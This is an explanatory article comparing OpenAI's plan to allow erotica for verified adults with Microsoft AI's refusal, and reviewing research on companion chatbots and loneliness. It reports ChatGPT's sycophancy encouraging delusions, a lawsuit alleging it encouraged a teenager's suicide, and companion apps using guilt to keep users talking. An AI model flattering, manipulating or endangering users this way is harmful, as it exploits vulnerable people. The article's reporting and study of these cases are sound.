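# Mustafa Suleyman and Sam Altman on erotic content and AI companions

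## What did Altman and Suleyman say in October 2025?

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that the company's chatbot, ChatGPT, would allow erotica for adults who had verified their age. On 23 October Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said at a conference in California that Microsoft would not provide such a service.

Suleyman runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, which includes the chatbot Copilot. He co-founded the start-up Inflection AI and, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), joined Microsoft early in 2024. He still held the job in November 2026, when *Microsoft AI CEO warns against trying to build conscious machines* (Christopher, 2026) reported on his views about machine consciousness.

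Microsoft also owns a large part of OpenAI. Rogelberg (2025), in *After Microsoft invested $13 billion into OpenAI*, reported that it had put $13 billion in money and computing power into the company since 2019. Five days after Suleyman's conference remarks, OpenAI (2025) announced a restructuring that left Microsoft with roughly 27 percent of its for-profit arm, a holding worth about $135 billion. Microsoft's income from OpenAI has grown large too. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, put it at $10 billion for the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's revenue. So Microsoft stood to profit if OpenAI built what Suleyman was refusing to build.

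An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. This includes ChatGPT, a general assistant that some people have chosen to use as a companion. Sexual content is a separate matter, since a person can ask a chatbot for an erotic short story without feeling attached to it, or become deeply attached to one that never produces anything sexual.

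Age gating means restricting a feature to users judged or shown to be above a certain age. The judging is the job of age prediction, software that estimates from a user's behaviour and account data whether that user is under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page, the company's software may look at the general topics a person talks about, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how long the account has existed. Age verification is proof: a live selfie or a government ID, which ChatGPT users send to an outside company called Persona. (The trade has its own vocabulary. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* classes OpenAI's "age prediction" as age inference, under the umbrella term "age assurance".)

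Age prediction requires nothing from users, but it is sometimes wrong. Age verification is more reliable, though users give up some privacy. In October 2025 OpenAI was still building its prediction system, and its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) dates the rollout to 20 January 2026.

### The months before the announcement

By the autumn, OpenAI was facing conflicting complaints from users who wanted a warmer ChatGPT and from grieving families and regulators who wanted a safer one.

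The complaints about warmth began in early August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. Heath recounted in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what’s next* that so many people missed talking to 4o that the company quickly brought it back. Part of what they missed was its sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter the user that OpenAI had been trying to remove. In an interview that month with the video journalist Cleo Abram, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, Altman called ChatGPT's sycophancy "the worst thing we've done in ChatGPT so far". He said most users had merely found it annoying, but it had encouraged delusions in some people with fragile mental states. He also found it "heartbreaking" that users were asking for the flattery back, some of them because nobody else had ever supported them.

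In the last week of August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself in the spring, sued OpenAI. They accused the company of driving their son into isolation and actively encouraging his death, The Decoder reported. OpenAI responded with several safety measures. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, OpenAI first began sending some conversations that showed acute distress to its slower "reasoning" models, which it said apply safety guidelines more consistently, and promised controls that would let parents link their accounts to their teenagers'. In September, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, opened an inquiry into how chatbots from OpenAI and other companies could harm children and teenagers.

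By contrast, a competitor, Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had given its chatbot Grok a flirtatious companion in July called Ani, drawn as a young woman in anime style. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) described Grok as the most permissive of the large chatbots, with companions designed for sexual role-play.

On 16 September, Altman (2025) had already written in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that ChatGPT would not flirt much by default, "but if an adult user asks for it, they should get it". Teenagers would not get it even if they asked. He said the company's internal phrase for this policy was "Treat our adult users like adults". In early October, at its developer conference, OpenAI published guidelines that promised support for "mature (18+) experiences" once age verification was in place. Futurism's *A Company of Integrity* (2025) highlighted this passage.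 The post of 14 October added little to these documents except the word "erotica" and a date.

### Altman's posts of 14 and 15 October

The first post, on the social network X, ran to a few short paragraphs and made four claims.

Altman began by saying that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, which had made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many people without mental health problems. He did not say which restrictions he meant, but GPT-5's cooler manner and the measures that followed the Raine lawsuit both fit the description. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says ChatGPT will become friendly again* (2025) connected the change to feedback that ChatGPT had lost some of its charm.

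He then said that the company had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", had "new tools", and could therefore "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". The rest of the post depends on this claim. Altman may have been right, but he offered no figures or other evidence and did not say what the tools were. Parental controls were about two weeks old. Newsio's *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t ‘moral police of the world’* (2025), a copy of a CNBC report, adds that on the same day Altman described the serious issues as mitigated, OpenAI announced a council of eight experts to advise it on how AI affects users' mental health, emotions and motivation.

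Third, Altman said OpenAI would release a version of ChatGPT "in a few weeks" that could behave more like what people had enjoyed in 4o, according to The Hill's *Altman says ChatGPT will soon allow erotica for adult users*. It could answer in a very human-like way, use a lot of emoji or "act like a friend", but only if the user wanted that, "not because we are usage-maxxing" (trying to increase the time people spend in the app).

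Altman mentioned erotica last and gave it a later date. He said that in December, as age gating rolled out "more fully", OpenAI would "allow even more, like erotica for verified adults", but OpenAI missed that date. In a separate post, he added that users "won't get it unless you ask for it", according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025). He did not say whether erotica meant only text or also voice and images. "Verified" suggests proof of age rather than a software estimate, but he did not specify that either.

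A chatbot that acts like a friend raises different worries from one that writes erotica, but the post conflated the two. In the days that followed, Amanda Askell, who works on philosophical questions at the AI company Anthropic, said that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships, according to 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality*. She was more worried about the relationships because they could leave users vulnerable to the company that runs the AI.

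Most of the public argument was about the erotica. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American group that campaigns against pornography, called on OpenAI to reverse the decision. The investor Mark Cuban predicted that the move would "backfire. Hard", because no parent would trust the age gate to keep their children out.

Altman responded to the reaction with a longer post on 15 October. The Daily Beast's *Sam Altman Scrambles to Clear Up His ChatGPT Porn Post* (2025) quotes him as writing that the erotica point had blown up "much more than I thought it was going to" and that he had meant it as "just one example of us allowing more user freedom for adults". He then wrote the sentence that made the headlines: "We are not the elected moral police of the world." He compared what OpenAI wanted to do with the way society sets boundaries elsewhere, such as with R-rated films.

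NDTV's *Sam Altman Responds To AI Porn On ChatGPT* reports the exceptions listed in the same post. OpenAI would put safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers, and it would still not allow "things that cause harm to others". It would treat users in a mental health crisis "very different from users who are not", and it was not loosening any policies related to mental health.

That last assurance seems to conflict with Altman's post from the day before, in which he called the restrictions a mental-health precaution and said OpenAI would relax them. Most likely, OpenAI had been applying the precaution to everybody and now meant to apply it only to people at risk. But this policy works only if the company can tell who is at risk, and The Daily Beast pointed out that Altman had not explained how OpenAI would identify users in crisis or how it would treat them differently.

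### The "sexbot avatar" remark

Journalists soon found a remark from Altman's August interview with Abram, who had asked him for a decision that was best for the world but not best for winning. Altman replied that OpenAI could do plenty of things that would "juice growth or revenue" in the short term but be "very misaligned" with its long-term goal of serving its users, and that the company was sometimes tempted. When Abram pressed him for an example, Altman paused for five seconds, by 404 Media's count, and said, "Well, we haven't put a sexbot avatar in ChatGPT yet." Abram remarked that this would probably get people to spend more time in the app, and Altman replied, "Apparently it does."

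Later in August, Altman was blunter at a dinner with reporters. He said some companies would make "Japanese anime sex bots" because they thought they had found something that works. He added, "You will not see us do that." PC Gamer's *You will definitely see some companies go make Japanese anime sex bots* read the remark as a possible dig at Musk and Grok.

Read literally, Altman's October post did not contradict his earlier remark about a sexbot avatar, although Futurism called it a remarkable change of tune. A sexbot avatar is a character with a face, a voice and a persona, like Ani, and in October he promised erotica without mentioning any character. The word "yet" in his earlier remark had also left him some room. At the dinner, he had said that OpenAI would try to let people use ChatGPT the way they want without exploiting those with "really fragile mental states", which is close to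 what he wrote on 15 October.

Altman's framing did change, though. In August he had used a sexual product as an example of chasing growth at users' expense, but by October he was presenting sexual content as an example of respecting what adult users want. An erotic text feature could plausibly keep people in the app longer too, yet Altman did not return to the worry he had raised with Abram, apart from a brief denial of "usage-maxxing" that was about the friendlier personality.

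### What Suleyman said

Suleyman spoke on Thursday 23 October at the Paley International Council Summit in Menlo Park, California. According to a CNBC report copied by Newsio (2025), he said of "simulated erotica" (CNBC's quotation marks), "That's just not a service we're going to provide," and added, "Other companies will build that." Rogelberg reports that Suleyman said the trend was already visible in "some of these avatars" and in people "leaning into the kind of sexbot, erotica direction". Suleyman called this "very dangerous" and said that "we should be making conscious decisions to avoid those kinds of things".

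Suleyman doesn't name OpenAI or Altman in any of those quoted sentences. His mention of avatars fits Grok better than ChatGPT, which at that point had neither a companion character nor an erotica setting. Fortune's headline described him as "slamming erotica features like ChatGPT's", but the headline writer added both the word "slamming" and the link to ChatGPT.

Suleyman went further in a CNN interview that appeared the same week, as Microsoft unveiled new Copilot features. Duffy, in *We're making an AI that you can trust your kids to use*, reports that Microsoft was ruling out romantic, flirtatious and erotic content, even for adults. That list is her wording, but she quotes him as saying, "That's just not something that we will pursue." If her summary is accurate, Microsoft is excluding much more than pornography. In September Altman had written that ChatGPT should flirt with adults who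 ask it to, which Copilot would refuse to do.

The companies also differ in how they deal with children. OpenAI's plan gives adults and minors different products, so it needs a reliable way to tell them apart. Suleyman told CNN that he wanted to make "an AI that you trust your kids to use", and that Microsoft should therefore not need a separate mode for young users. Applying the same limits to everyone removes most of the need to identify minors, but it also means adults can't choose looser limits.

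The CNN article also gives Copilot 100 million monthly users and ChatGPT 800 million, but OpenAI's figure was a weekly count. Heath had put ChatGPT at 700 million users a week in August, and a Reuters report carried by LexisNexis in January 2026 gave 800 million weekly active users. Anyone who uses a service in a given week also counts towards that month, so ChatGPT's lead was probably bigger than the eight to one that CNN's figures imply.

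A third phrase, about "sex robots", comes from Suleyman's separate interview with MIT Technology Review. Windows Central put his quote "we will never build a sex robot" in a headline alongside OpenAI's change of policy, so it reads like a retort. Similarly, Altman wrote "erotica", but NDTV and The Daily Beast used "porn" in their headlines.

The two men stated different policies on separate occasions and were not debating each other. Altman's "moral police" post came eight days before Suleyman spoke at the summit, so it cannot have been an answer to him, although reports that print the two remarks side by side can give that impression. In Rogelberg's article, Altman makes the remark "in return" to Cuban, not Suleyman. OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked for comment on Suleyman's remarks, and the coverage includes no reply from Altman to Suleyman.

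## Why do the two companies draw the line in different places?

Altman based his argument on what adults should be free to do, while Suleyman based his on how closely a chatbot should resemble a person. Someone could agree with both, believing that adults may read whatever erotica they like but that nobody should build software that passes for a lover. The two positions conflict over products like Grok's Ani, which some adults want because they seem like people.

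### Altman's argument

Altman never set out his case step by step, but his posts and OpenAI's published rules suggest something like this:

1. Adults may choose for themselves what legal material they read and write, as long as they harm nobody else.
2. The maker of a general-purpose tool should not use it to enforce the maker's own taste.
3. Minors and people in a mental health crisis need more protection than other users, and OpenAI can protect them with separate rules.
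4. Therefore ChatGPT should write erotica for adults who ask for it.

Much of this was already in the September post on teen safety. Altman wrote that OpenAI wanted to extend users' freedom as far as it could without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. Besides flirtation, he gave what he called a much more difficult example. ChatGPT should not by default explain how to commit suicide, but it should help an adult write a story that depicts one. It should refuse to help a teenager with the same story.

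The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, reflects the idea that the company should keep its own taste out of the matter. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025), which announced a revision that February, committed the company to "intellectual freedom" and to AI use "without arbitrary restrictions". The version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) includes the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. ChatGPT should write the plan, and OpenAI counts it as a violation if ChatGPT raises ethical questions first. Given this position, OpenAI would have trouble refusing to write a sex scene for an adult on grounds of taste.

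Still, an adult's freedom to read erotica does not oblige OpenAI to write it. A bookshop that doesn't stock erotica doesn't restrict anyone's freedom, because customers can buy it elsewhere. Altman could reply that ChatGPT is more like a word processor than a bookshop, and that people would rightly object to a word processor that blocked certain scenes. But ChatGPT composes the scene itself, and it can play the lover in a conversation. Autonomy is therefore a good reason to think it acceptable for OpenAI to offer erotica, but a weaker reason to think OpenAI should.

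### OpenAI's written policy on sexual content

Altman's announcement ran ahead of OpenAI's own rules. Thirteen days after his post, the Model Spec still had ChatGPT refuse explicit erotica by default.

Sexual content involving minors, whether fictional or real, is the only content that OpenAI prohibits in every circumstance. OpenAI puts erotica and gore in a milder category, "sensitive" content, which ChatGPT may produce only where the context makes it appropriate, for example in science, history, news or art. If a user asks for a "steamy story" about two people having sex on a train, ChatGPT should write one that keeps the sexual tension but leaves out the explicit detail. It may also translate or correct explicit text that the user pastes in, since the user already has the material.

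OpenAI classes the ban on erotica as a "system" rule, which the company can lift but users and outside developers cannot. OpenAI wrote that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec in May 2024. It was exploring how to allow erotica and gore "in age-appropriate contexts", while drawing a hard line against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. The plan for ChatGPT later became known as adult mode, which would let adults have erotic text conversations. OpenAI told Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, that Altman's announcement was part of its plan to build on the Model Spec, so the company at least saw it as a continuation of existing policy.

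In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users under 18. It promised to put teenagers' safety first, even when this conflicts with other goals, and to "treat teens like teens", neither talking down to them nor treating them as adults.

### Finding the people who need protection

Altman's conclusion holds only if OpenAI can recognise both minors and people in crisis.

Altman proposed that ChatGPT apply its under-18 rules whenever a user's age was in doubt. In some cases or countries OpenAI might also ask for ID, which he admitted was a privacy compromise for adults but thought worthwhile. The under-18 default would still miss a 15-year-old whom the software wrongly classified as an adult with high confidence. Requiring proof of age before any erotica would stop many such users.

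People in crisis are harder to recognise because there is no document to check. An adult can become suicidal or delusional a month after uploading a driving licence, and ChatGPT would have to detect this from the conversation. The Model Spec gives examples of the signs, such as a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to "universal truths" and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. ChatGPT should suggest rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one, and should not search for flights.

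Emotional reliance, an attachment to a chatbot strong enough to displace other people or harm the user's daily life, may produce no such signs. Someone who has stopped seeing friends and spends every evening in a happy erotic conversation with ChatGPT might never type anything alarming. Altman's exceptions for teenagers and users in a mental health crisis don't cover an adult in this situation.

Altman could accept that safeguards will miss some vulnerable adults, as most societies do with alcohol. He can't easily accept the same risk for teenagers, because he has promised to put their safety ahead of freedom.

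### Objections from Cuban, Ji and Adler

Mark Cuban predicted that the plan would backfire, partly because parents who doubted the age gate would move their children to other chatbots. This could happen even if the age gate worked well, because parents have no good way to check it. Losing their trust would hurt OpenAI's business, but it wouldn't show that any child had been harmed.

In further posts, Cuban wrote, "This is not about porn" (Roytburg, 2025, *Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI's new plan…*). He was worried about children developing "relationships" with a chatbot that could take them in "very personal directions". This worry is reasonable, but keeping erotica out of ChatGPT would only partly address it.

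Cuban's best point was about young adults. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) quotes him as doubting that OpenAI could "age gate successfully enough" and adding that he could not rule out psychological damage to young adults, because nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be. Even an accurate age check would let a 19-year-old through. Altman would have to answer that 19-year-olds are entitled to take the risk, or that the risk is small.

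Jessica Ji is an analyst at a Georgetown University think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She told Nolan that OpenAI had seen "a strong demand signal from users". The company might be trying to keep its existing users while attracting others from specialised companion services such as Replika. She also thought the public announcement might be aimed at the people demanding this kind of product. Almost six thousand people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o, the warmer model that OpenAI had replaced in August.

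Ji put erotic content in the same "bucket of emotional engagement" as the relationships people have with chatbots. If she is right, OpenAI can't treat erotica as another kind of text, like horror or satire, because some users will want it from a particular character they feel close to. Market pressure gives OpenAI a reason to want the risks to be small, though it doesn't prove that the company misjudged them.

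Steven Adler's objection is the most damaging, because he accepts most of Altman's premises. Adler worked at OpenAI for four years. In the spring of 2021, when he led its product safety team, the team found that a customer's text-based role-playing game was using OpenAI's models to generate sexual fantasies. Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI introduced the sexual material itself. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's shortened version of Adler's October 2025 New York Times essay, cites one analysis in which more than 30 percent of players' conversations were explicitly lewd.

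After months of debate, OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. Adler's colleagues did not want to be morality police, but they had no tools for managing erotica safely. In *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*, Tangermann quotes Adler as writing that erotica was not "bad per se". Adler worried about users' intense emotional attachment to chatbots, and he thought "volatile sexual interactions" were risky for those who already seemed to be struggling with their mental health.

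So in 2021 OpenAI had much the same values as Altman in 2025 but reached the opposite conclusion. The difference was Altman's claim that the company had now mitigated the serious mental health problems. Adler wanted evidence, and wrote that if OpenAI had good reason to think it was ready, "it should show its work". That same week OpenAI had published estimates of how many ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal planning. Adler welcomed the figures but noted that OpenAI gave none for earlier months, so nobody outside the company could tell whether things were improving. He proposed regular public reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish on other safety matters.

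Adler asked OpenAI only to publish the same measurements more than once, not to prove that erotica is harmless. He had some reason not to take the company's word. In the spring of 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a sycophantic version of ChatGPT, and it later admitted that it had not tested for sycophancy. Adler estimated that such a test would cost less than $10 in computing power.

### Suleyman's argument

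Suleyman had published the reasoning behind his October remarks two months earlier, in his 19 August essay *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (Suleyman, 2025). He argued that companies should not build "seemingly conscious AI", his term for AI that is not conscious but gives a convincing impression that it is. He listed eight features that would together create this impression.

| Feature | What the user would see |
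|---|---|
| Language | Fluent, persuasive and emotionally resonant conversation |
| Empathetic personality | A distinctive character that seems to understand the user |
| Memory | References to past conversations, which look like shared experience |
| Claim of subjective experience | Statements about what it likes and how a past conversation felt |
| Sense of self | A consistent account of itself, and perhaps a face it can recognise as its own |
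| Intrinsic motivation | Apparent desires of its own, such as curiosity |
| Goal setting and planning | An ability to break down vague goals and adapt to setbacks |
| Autonomy | Freedom to set goals and use tools with few approvals |

Suleyman thought developers could build such a system within two or three years, mostly with existing techniques. He expected it to appear only if someone deliberately combined the features, though he thought anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits could do much of the work.

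Suleyman expected people to become attached to AI because of how they recognise minds. People can't observe another person's consciousness, so they effortlessly infer it from behaviour. A chatbot that remembers, talks and seems to have feelings can lead them to make the same inference. Memory would also build trust, and users might start to seek the AI's approval. Suleyman said this had already begun. Some people reportedly believed that their AI was God, or had fallen in love with it, and consciousness researchers were getting a flood of emails asking whether a chatbot was conscious and whether it was OK to love it.

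Consciousness is a large part of why people have moral and legal rights, so people who believe their AI can suffer will then demand legal rights to protect it. Their belief will be very hard to refute, since there is no established test for consciousness in a machine. Suleyman feared that this would create a bitter new political division and distract from the rights and welfare of humans and animals.

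Suleyman is clearly right that people attribute minds to chatbots. His view that campaigns for AI rights are a mistake is less convincing, because it holds only if AIs have no experiences. He wrote that there was "zero evidence" of conscious AI, but also that the science of detecting it was in its infancy. If researchers don't yet know how to look for consciousness, their not having found it is only weak evidence that AIs lack it.

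Suleyman's August essay does not mention erotica. He made the link on 23 October, when, Rogelberg reports, he repeated his warning about AI that mimics people and said "You can already see it with some of these avatars". His quoted remarks don't explain why erotic avatars count as an early case, but his list of what developers should leave out suggests a reason. To be convincing as a lover, a character like Ani must appear to want the user and to enjoy the conversation. It therefore has to claim subjective experience and show motivation, two of the things he most wanted developers to leave out. An erotic short story does neither, so his argument counts heavily against erotic companions and hardly at all against explicit fiction, although Microsoft refuses both.

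He also argued that vulnerable users may become dependent on a chatbot or lose touch with reality, and that society may grant rights to machines that shouldn't have them. These two risks are easy to confuse, but either can occur without the other. Someone can be badly hurt by an attachment to a chatbot while knowing that it feels nothing, and a healthy person with no such attachment can conclude that AIs deserve legal protection. Research on loneliness and dependence is relevant to the danger to users but has little bearing on AI rights.

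By 2026, Suleyman's main argument was about AI rights, and it now focused on control. In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, published on 16 September 2026, Suleyman (2026) criticised Anthropic for training its model Claude on a document that treats Claude's moral status as uncertain. He argued that an AI that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He had also become more definite about AI consciousness. In 2025 he called the debate over whether AI is really conscious a distraction for the time being, but he opened the 2026 essay by stating that AIs are not conscious, and later argued that consciousness is very likely biological.

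### How warm can Copilot get?

A chatbot that refuses to flirt can still seem like a person. Will Douglas Heaven pressed Suleyman on this in the MIT Technology Review interview, because Microsoft was making Copilot warmer while its AI chief was warning against lifelike machines. The new Copilot had a better memory for what users told it, an animated character called Mico, and a conversation style called Real Talk in which it pushed back more.

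Memory and an engaging personality are both on Suleyman's own list. Real Talk should reduce sycophancy, but a chatbot that disagrees with people may seem more like a person than one that flatters them. The warmth was also deliberate. In a 2024 Wired interview quoted by Fortune (2025), Suleyman looked forward to a "companion that really gets to know you" and said he thought it "isn't going to feel like a computer anymore". Windows Central associates him with a vision of AI companions with "a permanent identity", which sounds a lot like the sense of self he warned about.

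Suleyman replied to Heaven that people set boundaries in their relationships all the time, and that a chatbot's personality can have them too. A good colleague can be funny, supportive and frank without the friendship turning romantic.

This is a fair answer to the charge that warmth must lead to romance. It is a weaker answer to Suleyman's own August essay, because it explains how Copilot should behave by comparing it to a person. He gave a better answer in the essay, where he wrote that the features were not bad in themselves and that an AI should always present itself as an AI, without claiming feelings such as jealousy or shame. He also suggested building in small interruptions that remind users what they are talking to. On this view, the most important boundary is Copilot's refusal to claim an inner life, and the ban on flirting is secondary. Users may not keep in mind that they are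 talking to an AI after a year of conversations with something that remembers their birthday and has a face, and Suleyman's own account of how readily people see minds in things suggests that many won't.

### Adults' choices and company profits

Microsoft's ban also overrides the choices of adults who are at no particular risk, such as a 40-year-old who wants help with a sex scene in a novel. Suleyman's answer, in effect, was that other companies will offer the service. The ban restricts these adults less because they can go elsewhere.

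But the same answer weakens the argument that the ban protects users, since those who want an erotic companion can get one from a company that may take less care. It also fits badly with his wider aim, since in August he wanted the entire industry to agree on norms against seemingly conscious AI, with some safeguards "perhaps by law". If he succeeded, adults who wanted a convincing artificial lover would have nowhere else to go, and he would need to defend overriding their choice directly. He could point to the harm to others, since his fear about AI rights concerns everybody and not just the user. Altman's principle allows limits of that kind, so the two men would then be arguing about whether the harm is real.

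Both companies also had money at stake. OpenAI needed growth. Roytburg cites Deutsche Bank research that found European demand for OpenAI's subscriptions had been flat. Nolan cites an Ark Invest estimate that adult AI platforms had taken 14.5 percent of a market OnlyFans used to dominate, up from 1.5 percent a year earlier. Microsoft puts Copilot into Windows and its Edge browser, which employers and schools use, so it had less to gain from erotica and more to lose from a scandal. It was also moving away from OpenAI, which had reportedly signed a $300 billion computing deal with Microsoft's rival Oracle, and a reputation for restraint would help distinguish Copilot from ChatGPT.

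None of this refutes either man's argument. Adults have the same claim to make their own choices whether or not OpenAI profits from them, and Microsoft's interest in selling a more sober product doesn't make a machine that imitates a person any safer. The money matters more when the public has to take a company's word for something, as with Altman's claim to have mitigated the mental health risks, or any assurance from Microsoft that people won't come to see its friendlier Copilot as a person.

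## Do companion and erotic chatbots harm the people who use them?

Companion and erotic chatbots probably don't do most adults much harm over a few weeks. When researchers have randomly assigned people to chat with a friendly AI for two to four weeks, average loneliness and wellbeing have barely changed. Attachment is more of a worry, because people become more attached to a chatbot that behaves like a friend. Nearly all of this research is about companionship, and very little is about erotica.

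### Relief after one conversation

The best evidence that chatbots help comes from Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Loneliness fell by about a fifth among those who talked to the chatbot, roughly as much as among those who talked to a person. YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing felt lonelier. The chatbot's effect was 0.25 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small. The chatbot group had only 54 people, but the team found similar results in larger experiments.

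A chatbot's warmth seems to affect how much it reduces loneliness. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, a caring chatbot reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for a businesslike assistant running on the same model. The main reason was that people felt heard. This helps explain why some users were so upset when OpenAI took away GPT-4o.

The researchers also had 314 people talk to the chatbot every day for a week. Loneliness dropped by about 6 points after a typical session, but most of that drop had disappeared by the next day. A comparison group of 362 people, who only filled in the loneliness survey, also became less lonely over the week, if anything slightly faster. So the chatbot briefly relieved loneliness each day, with no sign that the relief accumulated.

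### Trials lasting two to four weeks

In a trial published in 2026, Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had 296 first-semester students do one of three things every day for two weeks: text a fellow student they didn't know, chat with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or write one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9 percent among students who texted a person and by about 2 percent in the other two groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Chatting with Sam did improve students' mood in the moment. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers stress that they did not find chatbots harmful, and that more isolated people, such as the elderly, might benefit more from them than students do.

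Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect. A follow-up four weeks later found the word games more habit-forming than Replika, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026).

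*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, which recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and acted as if they were invested in the user.

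The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health compared with the cold ones. The estimate was 0.00 standard deviations, with a margin of error of 0.05, so any real effect is probably tiny. Loneliness and social connection did not change significantly either.

But people did become more attached to the warm versions. They felt 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and were about 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. People rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth, as the novelty wore off.

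Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" no longer matching "liking", as happens in addiction. They found this pattern in 23 percent of participants. By their estimate, one extra person develops it for every 23 who use a warm AI instead of a cold one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also about personal and emotional topics. They call it a signal of dependency. That may be too strong, because the pattern is based on trends in people's own ratings over only four weeks, and sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access.

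Most participants in these trials hadn't sought out an AI companion, and they talked to one for around ten minutes a day. The results therefore provide little evidence about people who spend hours every evening with an AI partner.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025), a joint study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Among the 981 who finished, those who spent more time on it ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. The link with loneliness was weak (a regression coefficient of 0.03 on a scale from 1 to 4), and the link with emotional dependence was stronger (0.10 on a scale from 1 to 5).

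"Heavy" use in this trial was light by the standards of companion apps. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28, according to Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly overall, but the researchers note that holidays or the time of year could explain this. Fewer than four in ten of the 2,539 people they recruited finished the trial.

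A chatbot can relieve loneliness even though its heaviest users are the loneliest. Lonely people may use chatbots more, just as people in more pain take more painkillers, which still help them. The relief may also last an hour while the habit does damage over months, because a pleasant evening with a chatbot leaves less time for friends and perhaps less reason to call them.

The MIT and OpenAI trial doesn't show which of these explanations is right. The researchers randomly assigned the kind of chatbot (text or voice) and the kind of topic, but participants chose how long to talk, so the finding about heavy use is only a correlation. ChatGPT may have kept people from their friends, or people who were getting lonelier may have talked to it more. Something else, such as a breakup in the second week, could also have caused both the loneliness and the heavy use, and adjusting for loneliness at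 the start doesn't account for that.

For their 2026 paper *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their social use of chatbots later felt lonelier, and people who became lonelier later used chatbots more. Folk told 404 Media that the two effects were small and similar in size. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn advise against drawing strong conclusions.

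Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a site where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing, by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The users who were most involved with chatbots also spent less time with other people in person, which explained much of the link. This fits the idea that chatbots displace friends, but the researchers measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so they can't show which changed first.

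It is unclear whether lonely people are the most at risk from companion chatbots or have the most to gain. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes an earlier survey of 1,131 Character.AI users, in which members of the same group found that intense use was associated with low wellbeing among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. But *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion users had higher wellbeing, and the link was strongest among the loneliest. Both findings are correlations, and nobody has yet explained why they differ.

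### Companion apps that won't let users leave

Some of the harm may come from how companies design their apps. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six apps respond to a goodbye. They used GPT-4o to play the user and collected 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37 percent of replies used guilt, pressure or hints of something more to come to keep the user talking. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. Flourish, a wellness app, never did this, so a companion app can be built without these tactics.

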